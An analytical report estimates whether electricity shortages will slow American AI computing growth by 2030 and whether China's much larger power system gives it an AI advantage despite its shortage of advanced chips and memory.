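1. American AI data centres will need 30–80 GW by 2030. To be cautious, assume 100 GW.
2. Makers of gas turbines plan to produce more than 200 GW worldwide by 2030, and older forecasts for the United States alone exceed 100 GW.
3. Developers can keep installing at least 40 GW of solar a year, the 2024 rate.
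4. Data centres that cut their draw at peak times could use much of the grid's spare capacity.
5. Power costs about a tenth as much as chips, so companies will pay extra to get it quickly.
6. Shortages of power will therefore add months to construction, but not years, and growth will depend mainly on how much companies want to spend on AI.

Epoch AI doesn't give a single total for these sources, but its main figures add up to nearly twice the 100 GW.

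| Source | Assumption | Contribution by 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 100 GW of new American plants, credited at 80% | 80 |
| Solar | 200 GW over five years, divided by five | 40 |
| Flexible data centres | They give up 0.25% of their electricity | 76 |
| Total | – | 196 |

The main weakness of this sum is that AI companies will not get all the new plants. NERC's forecast implies that peak demand will grow by about 22 GW a year, of which data centres account for 8–12 GW in the medium and high scenarios of Blanford and colleagues. Other customers would then need 50–70 GW over five years, more than 40% of the 120 GW from gas and solar. That would leave 50–70 GW for data centres, well short of 100 GW unless they are flexible. Replacing closed coal plants would leave even less, as CSIS points out.

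The gas figure also looks high. CSIS reported that EIA's data showed nearly 30 GW of new gas plants coming online by 2030, while a broader survey by S&P found that more than 70 GW was possible. At 80%, those totals would contribute between 24 and 56 GW. PJM's 7% rating for solar would reduce solar's contribution from 40 GW to 14 GW.

On the other hand, the sum leaves out batteries, although Epoch AI expects the country could have 100 GW by 2030. At the 30% that PJM projects for 2032/33, they would count for 30 GW. Some of the 100 GW of demand also comes from data centres that already have power. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends much more on flexible data centres than the long list of sources suggests.

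### How the argument fared in 2026

Epoch AI was right that developers would turn to gas and pay extra for speed. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, although most of it is far from construction. The same group estimates that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy at currently proposed dedicated power projects by 2032, so the off-grid solar that Epoch AI considered promising has hardly started. Voluntary agreements have brought some progress on flexibility, but FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to require it.

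The length of the delays mostly fits the forecast. Abilene's third and fourth buildings were at least three months late, while those in Santa Clara will have waited about three years and those in New Mexico may slip by one or two years. Epoch AI called its 100 GW figure aggressive in December 2025, but by July 2026 it estimated that the trend was heading there. Developers may therefore have less slack than Epoch AI expected.

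But a delay of some months costs a great deal of computing when computing grows this fast. If every site opens late by the same amount, growth continues at the same rate but from a lower level. With a doubling time of seven months, the loss at any given date is:

| Delay | Less computing than without the delay |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 45% |
| 12 months | 70% |

The dispute between CSIS and Epoch AI is therefore smaller than it appears. A constant six-month delay would leave the country with little more than half the computing it could otherwise have had, but growth would slow only if the delays got longer.

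Horton, who used to work on energy policy for the British government, expects a shortage of power to slow the growth of AI computing. She says that developers usually avoid the wait for large turbines by using portable ones, but that these also take longer to get as more developers order them. If AI's power demand keeps growing tenfold every five years, it will reach 500 GW by 2035. Horton equates this with all the electricity Americans now buy, which is right only if the data centres run at full power all year. At half capacity, they would use about 2,200 TWh a year, still around half of current US generation.

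She also argues that off-grid systems can't work at gigawatt scale because high-voltage transformers take five years or more to arrive. But developers found the equipment they needed for the large on-site gas plants at Colossus 2 and Abilene. Her broader warning about the 2030s is stronger. Like the turbine makers, transformer companies expanded for the construction boom around 2000, and ABB, one of the largest, later had to close factories. Transformer companies may not expand as fast again unless AI companies commit to orders well in advance.

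### Chips, money and workers

More electricity would have added little computing if companies had no more chips to plug in. In January 2026, C.C. Wei, head of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, told investors that when he asked cloud companies about their power supply, they said TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Memory is scarce too. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory in AI chips, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. TSMC and SK Hynix benefit from the impression that their products are scarce. Wei and Nadella gave contradictory accounts within a few months of each other, but both were probably right about different companies or different months.

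Buyers bid up the price of whatever is scarcest, so profits are another clue to what limits AI's growth. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs argues that the chip and memory companies that earn roughly 90% of AI's profits are not the physical bottleneck, and that power, cooling and grid equipment will decide whether AI can grow. But those profits arguably suggest that chips and memory are the bottleneck for now. Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue as net income, which would be difficult if its customers had more chips than they could use. Nvidia's profits may also be high because it has few competitors, however, and gas turbine makers have been raising prices too.

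Money could become a tighter limit than either. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Goldman expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and to finance about 35% of their capital spending with it. That implies capital spending of about $1.2 trillion if all the debt goes toward it. An August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. But companies that depend on lenders are more exposed to delays, because they pay interest on a site before it earns anything.

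A shortage of skilled workers is harder to separate from a shortage of power. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Fortune that he expects large labour shortages in the energy sector. Electricians and line workers build both data centres and the substations that serve them, so a shortage of these workers delays both. A developer may describe the delay as a power problem even if the region has enough power plants.

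In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several bottlenecks would allow by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, while chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. The power limit is still 500 times what xAI used to train Grok 3 in 2025, so even the tightest limit can leave room for years of rapid growth.

### Training runs that need several gigawatts

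A company can serve its users from many data centres, but it has usually trained each large model in one place. EPRI estimated in August 2025 that the largest training runs drew 100–150 MW and would need 1–2 GW by 2028. Epoch AI gives a range of 4–16 GW for 2030. To reach that range from 150 MW in 2025, the power drawn by the largest run would have to grow 1.9- to 2.5-fold a year.

The high end is possible because developers can't keep limiting power demand by training models for longer. Training runs already exceed 100 days, and a model that takes much longer may be out of date when it is finished. EPRI therefore expects runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, compared with 25–50% in the past.

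No data centre that Epoch AI tracks would reach 4 GW by 2028, so developers may have to split training between sites. In the simplest method, every site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and average them so all the copies stay the same.

The connection between sites has to be fast enough for this exchange. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each site sends two bytes for each of them. A fibre link carrying 10 terabits per second would send those 16 terabits in 1.6 seconds. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 3,000 km of fibre in about 15 milliseconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds less than a tenth to it, and engineers can avoid some of that delay by sending data while the chips compute.

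EPRI reports that companies have demonstrated this kind of synchronisation between data centres 15–50 miles apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft and Google are already building connected gigawatt-scale data centres.

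Splitting a training run across sites reduces the strain on any one local grid, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed. Ten 1 GW sites still need 10 GW of generation, and each needs its own substation and permits. The main benefit is that a company can use power wherever it becomes available first.

### From power to AI progress

A large loss of computing would not necessarily slow AI progress by the same amount, because developers also find ways to train better models with the same computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

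Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes less than a quarter of the computing EPRI estimates for Grok 3, which xAI trained at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. With the same chips and number of days, such a model would need under 40 MW. The gigawatts now under construction are therefore mostly for other work, such as serving users and running experiments. Forecasts of 16 GW training runs are based on a trend that some leading models no longer follow.

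By a rough calculation, better algorithms could cut the delay that a power shortage causes in AI progress by about half. If available computing grows 3.3-fold a year and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, what a developer can achieve grows about tenfold a year. A six-month delay in computing would then leave a developer with 45% less computing than it would otherwise have had, but would set its progress back by about three months.

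The loss would be greater in practice, because researchers need computing to discover better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithmic progress fell behind by six months as well, AI would lose the whole six months. Such a delay would thus probably set AI back by three to six months, depending on what companies give up when computing is short. A company that protects its research has to limit its users or raise prices, which reduces the revenue it needs to pay for the next data centre.

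## Does China's larger power system give it an advantage in AI?

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can connect a new data centre much faster, but it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing. Most people on both sides of the argument accept these facts but disagree about whether America's shortage of power or China's shortage of advanced chips will last longer.

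### Output and capacity since 1990

The Chinese figures below come from official statistics and the American ones mainly from EIA.

| Year | Generation, China (TWh) | Generation, US (TWh) | Ratio | Capacity, China (GW) | Capacity, US (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 621 | 3,038 | 0.2 | 138 | 734 | 0.2 |
| 2000 | 1,356 | 3,802 | 0.4 | 319 | 812 | 0.4 |
| 2010 | 4,207 | 4,125 | 1.0 | 966 | 1,039 | 0.9 |
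| 2020 | 7,779 | about 4,000 | 1.9 | 2,202 | 1,116 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | about 10,500 | 4,430 | 2.4 | about 3,890 | 1,279 | 3.0 |

China began generating more electricity than the United States in about 2010. Over the next decade, its annual output grew by almost 3,600 TWh, nearly as much as the United States generates in a year, while US output stayed flat. But China has about four times as many people, and it generates about 7.5 MWh per person, the level the United States reached in 1970.

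The capacity figures are harder to compare because China's total is nameplate capacity without batteries, whereas EIA's uses lower summer ratings and includes batteries. When Huang said that China had twice as much energy, he was roughly right about generation but greatly understated China's lead in capacity, which solar farms have widened.

### What the new plants can generate

China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a commentator's blog post, counts 434 GW of that as wind and solar, and rightly warns against treating that capacity as power delivered to a data centre. The next table converts each country's additions into yearly generation using rough capacity factors.

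| Added in 2025 | Capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Expected generation (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: solar | 315 | 13% | 359 |
| China: wind | 119 | 23% | 240 |
| China: coal, gas and other | 109 | 48% | 458 |
| **China: total** | 543 | – | 1,057 |
| US: solar | 27 | 25% | 59 |
| US: wind and gas | 10 | 45% | 39 |
| US: batteries | 16 | – | 0 |
| **US: total** | 53 | – | 98 |

Converting capacity to average output reduces China's 543 GW to about 120 GW and America's 53 GW to about 11 GW. China's lead stays above ten to one because American developers also built mostly solar farms and batteries. In Davos, Musk divided solar capacity by four or five, which overstated China's average solar output. At a capacity factor of 13%, he should have divided by nearly eight.

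Actual output grew by much less than the table suggests, partly because many of the new Chinese plants opened late in the year and new coal plants often replace output from older ones. China's electricity consumption rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, roughly what Germany uses in a year and about four times the 120 TWh growth in US generation.

BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3.4 TW of generating capacity over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States, Energy Connects reports. If all of it were wind and solar in the same proportions as in 2025, it could generate about 4,700 TWh a year, slightly more than all American power plants do now. If Chinese demand grew by 5% a year, it would rise by only about 2,900 TWh in that time. The surplus would have to replace coal power or go to waste.

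### How China builds ahead of demand

China's central government sets targets for power plants and transmission lines in its five-year plans. State-owned companies build most of the large projects with loans from state-owned banks. Two of them, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of the network. Planners can therefore approve a group of desert solar farms together with the coal plants that back them up and the line that carries their output. In the United States, several investors and regulators would have to agree separately to each part.

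In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, a Shanghai-based electricity analyst at the consultancy The Lantau Group, said that the Chinese state pays for capacity before demand appears and accepts that some projects will fail. Most American investors, he said, want their money back in three to five years. That may be true of technology investors, but American utilities recover the cost of plants and lines from their customers over decades. The more important difference is that US regulators rarely let utilities charge customers for plants they may not need.

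China's best wind and sunshine are in the north and west, far from the cities on the coast. State Grid connects them with ultra-high-voltage lines, which operate at 800 kilovolts or more and lose little energy over long distances. The largest runs 3,300 km from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east and can carry 12 GW. It took about three years to build. The developers of SunZia, an American line about a quarter as long, waited 17 years to begin construction. The highest-capacity American lines can carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, according to a Weijin Research analysis translated in Ma's *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*.

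Residents in China also have less power to object. Satellite images in Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, show that builders demolished villages to make room for data centres in a district of Inner Mongolia where the technology company Huawei runs a large AI data centre.

### What it costs

This approach leaves China's coal and gas plants running at less than half of their capacity on average, and the share is falling as solar farms supply more of the daytime power. To keep coal plants available, the government introduced capacity payments in 2024. Since the start of 2026 these have been worth at least 165 yuan per kilowatt a year, or about $23 million for a 1 GW plant. The same plant would earn about $100 million in PJM at the July 2026 auction price. Chinese backup is cheap partly because coal plants cost much less to build there,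 but paying the whole coal fleet 165 yuan per kilowatt would still cost nearly $30 billion a year.

China also wastes wind and solar power when lines are full or when coal plants can't reduce their output far enough. In 2016 grid operators turned away about 17% of the country's potential wind power, and more than 40% in Gansu province. New lines brought the national share down to a few percent, but it rose again to roughly 5–6% for wind and solar in 2025. The power wasted that year came to more than 100 TWh, about as much as China's data centres used in 2024.

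Pollution is the largest drawback of China's power system. Coal still supplies more than half of the country's electricity, and generating a kilowatt-hour there emits roughly 50% more carbon dioxide than in the United States. Coal smoke also shortens lives, although newer plants have much better filters than those of 2010.

### The claim about China's reserve margin

Fishman told Roytburg that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80–100% nationwide, compared with about 15% on a typical American regional grid. This widely repeated figure seems to rest on his statement alone. Roytburg's article also contains at least one impossible claim, that a Chinese province's electricity supply matches India's. India generates about 2,000 TWh a year, and no Chinese province generates half that much.

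The word "never" is certainly wrong, because China's reserve margin must have been below 76% in 2004, when more than 20 provinces rationed electricity. China generated about 2,200 TWh that year, an average of 251 GW, and ended it with 442 GW of capacity. That capacity was 76% above average demand, and peak demand is always higher than the average.

China's margin is now much larger than Fishman said, if solar and wind farms are counted at full capacity. Chinese demand peaked at a record 1,508 GW in July 2025, and year-end capacity was 158% above that. But the same calculation gives the United States a margin of 69%, based on its peak of 759 GW that summer. Fishman is therefore comparing China's nameplate margin with an American planning figure that already discounts wind and solar.

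Accredited capacity is a fairer basis for comparison. The next table uses the PJM percentages that CSIS applied to the American fleet, with all thermal plants counted as coal and hydropower counted at 50% because it is unreliable in dry years.

| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 (GW) | Percentage | Accredited (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 1,540 | 84% | 1,294 |
| Hydropower | 450 | 50% | 225 |
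| Nuclear | 62 | 95% | 59 |
| Wind | 640 | 34% | 218 |
| Solar | 1,200 | 13% | 156 |
| Total | 3,892 | – | 1,952 |

On this basis, China's margin falls from 158% to 29%. The American margin, counting hydropower, oil plants and batteries, is roughly 4%. PJM's percentages don't suit either country perfectly, and 13% is probably too low for solar in China, where demand peaks in summer. Fishman's figure is therefore a poor measure, but he is right that China has a lot of spare capacity. If its margin fell to the American level, China could serve nearly 400 GW more peak demand, provided its lines could carry the power to customers.

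In the autumn of 2021, about 20 Chinese provinces rationed electricity, even though the country's nameplate capacity exceeded that summer's peak demand by almost 90%. Coal had become so expensive that power plants lost money at the prices regulators allowed, and many let their stocks run down. Some local governments also cut factories' supply to meet energy-saving targets. In August 2022, a drought halved hydropower output in Sichuan, and officials closed factories there for more than a week. China has since built more plants and let power prices follow fuel costs more closely, so a repeat of 2021 is less likely. But a province can still run short of fuel or water even when the country as a whole has spare capacity.

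### The case for an advantage

The most direct benefit for AI is speed in connecting new data centres to the grid. Fishman called these connections "a non-issue in China", Energy Connects reports. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there saw power as a "solved problem". Ma told Roytburg she was not an energy expert, and the people she met had reason to impress a visitor. However, forecasts support her account. BloombergNEF expects data centres to make up 6% of China's growth in electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, compared with 38% in the United States.

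Ma later cited an estimate by the financial group Macquarie that China's AI will need 1–5% as much power by 2030 as the country added over the previous five years. The American figure is 50–70%. Goldman Sachs expects China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times what all the world's data centres need. The IEA forecasts that need at 950 TWh, an average of 108 GW, so China's spare capacity would be at least 325 GW, close to the surplus calculated above.

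Huang drew the strongest conclusion, warning in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race" and citing cheaper energy and looser regulation, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Musk claimed only that China would escape the coming power shortage. Huang has also lobbied to sell more Nvidia chips in China, and a warning that China will win anyway supports his case.

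The Chinese government tries to direct data centres to the provinces with the most spare power. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme, which began in 2022, designated eight hubs and encouraged companies to move computing work from the crowded east to places such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. Officials want new data centres in the hubs to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, and plan to link computing centres across the country into a single network by 2028. The western sites are well suited to training but less convenient for services that need an instant response in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Some of the data centres that local governments built there have struggled to find customers.

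China's electricity price advantage over the places where American developers build data centres is small. Industrial power in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30% less than on the Chinese coast. With subsidies for data centres that use Chinese chips, the price has fallen below 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Weijin Research. Weijin compares this with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents, but large customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay about 6 cents.

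Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap. For that to happen, Chinese companies need enough chips to use the electricity.

### China's share of AI computing

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies largely on customs records. The gap is growing, since the American share of new computing capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

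*AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (PYMNTS, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate that China had 15% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers. That estimate covered a different set of machines, so the drop from 15% to 10% is not a reliable measure of decline.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the computing that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

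| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

Including rented computing, China has about an eighth of the world's AI computing, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Without the rented part, it has about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

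ChinaTalk considers the rented computing the least certain part, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of smuggling also vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (December 2026) that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1,400 watts each, that would be more than a million H100s.

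More than a third of the computing in ChinaTalk's count runs on other countries' electricity. Chinese companies rent it mainly in South-East Asia, where US export controls generally allow them to use chips that Nvidia can't sell to them directly. ServerNews reports that their use of foreign clouds could grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These companies would have little reason to rent computing abroad if electricity were what limited them, because China has so much of it.

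The AI chips in China use very little of its electricity. Huawei's Horinger data centre draws about 2.1 kW of electricity for computing per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would need about 4 GW, or 0.3% of the country's record peak demand. China could increase its AI computing tenfold and still use far less than its spare capacity.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they would provide only 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

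Huawei's main obstacle to making more AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled before the US restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half will use a slower type of memory. With domestic high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

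SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reached a similar view of the bottleneck in 2025. It estimated that China's most advanced chip plants could produce tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else, but that there would not be enough memory for them.

Other forecasts are more favourable to China. Wccftech's *China AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* reports that analysts at Bernstein expect a surplus of Chinese AI chips. China could have a surplus and still have far less computing than the United States, because demand depends on what Chinese companies will pay for domestic chips, and they often prefer Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to unstable, poorly documented Chinese software. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't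 complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

At the other extreme, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. That seems too strong. By Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would match half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though Huawei's plans fall far short of that.

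### Using more power to make up for weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system, links 384 chips to outperform a smaller group of better ones. It delivered about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, but used 3.9 times as much power. Each operation took 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on Huawei's system and 0.81 on Nvidia's, according to Weijin Research. The table applies this comparison to a data centre that would draw 1 GW with Nvidia's chips.

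| | Nvidia's system in the US | Huawei's system in China |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed for the same computing | 1.0 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Electricity a year at 80% of full power | 7.0 TWh | 16.2 TWh |
| Price per MWh | $91 | $56 |
| Yearly electricity bill | $640 million | $910 million |

The Chinese bill is about 42% higher despite the lower price. (Weijin Research writes that China spends 140% more per operation, but by its figures the Chinese cost is 140% of the American one.) If the American data centre paid $60 per MWh, as some do, the Chinese bill would be more than twice the American one. For the two bills to be equal, Chinese power would then have to cost $26 per MWh, less than half the subsidised price.

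Individual sites show a similar ratio. Huawei's Horinger site had 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of computing equipment in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 on 946 MW in the same month. The Huawei site therefore needed about 2.5 times as much power for the same amount of computing.

An extra $270 million a year is a much smaller handicap than the price of the chips, which cost billions. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 does 6.75 times as many operations, so replacing one would take $135,000 of Huawei chips. Spread over five years, the difference is $19,000 a year, while the additional electricity would cost about $1,400 a year if the newer chip is no more efficient than CloudMatrix. Free power would therefore remove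 only a small part of Huawei's disadvantage. That disadvantage disappears for work that depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, as much of inference does, because the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

Plentiful power hasn't helped Huawei build quickly either. Work at its Horinger site began in October 2023, and the site took almost three years to reach 170 MW. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW about 18 months after xAI began clearing the land, even though xAI had to bring its own gas turbines.

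### What would make electricity decisive

Electricity would matter much more if China had plenty of good chips. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's memory output for AI chips grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. If American AI reaches 100 GW by 2030, as recent trends suggest, it will have at least 100 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency. Huawei would need roughly six to eight years at its 2030 rate to make that many. Running them at Horinger's efficiency would take over 200 GW. China could probably supply that from the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects.

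Washington could change this sooner by allowing more chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. At 1,400 watts each, they would need only about 4 GW. The US government has allowed some H200 sales since December 2025, but Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 of the chips have reached mainland China. If Chinese and American companies could buy the same chips, fast grid connections would become a real advantage, because companies that got power first could start using their chips earlier.

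Chinese companies would also need money to buy the chips. The country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. State funding could cover some of the difference, as it does for power plants.

A participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing and AI capabilities after 2030. The participant argues that by then China may have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for making the most advanced chips, while the United States faces tighter limits on power. Epoch AI also doubts that China will have the machines for this before 2030. The forecast is plausible for the 2030s, but it requires China to solve its chip problem before the United States builds enough power plants and transmission lines,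 which American companies already have a reason to pay for.

A lead in computing also doesn't translate directly into better models. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has put Chinese companies about six months behind the most innovative Western ones, a small gap for a country with a tenth of the world's AI computing. Better algorithms and the use of foreign data centres probably do more to explain why the gap is so small than China's electricity does.
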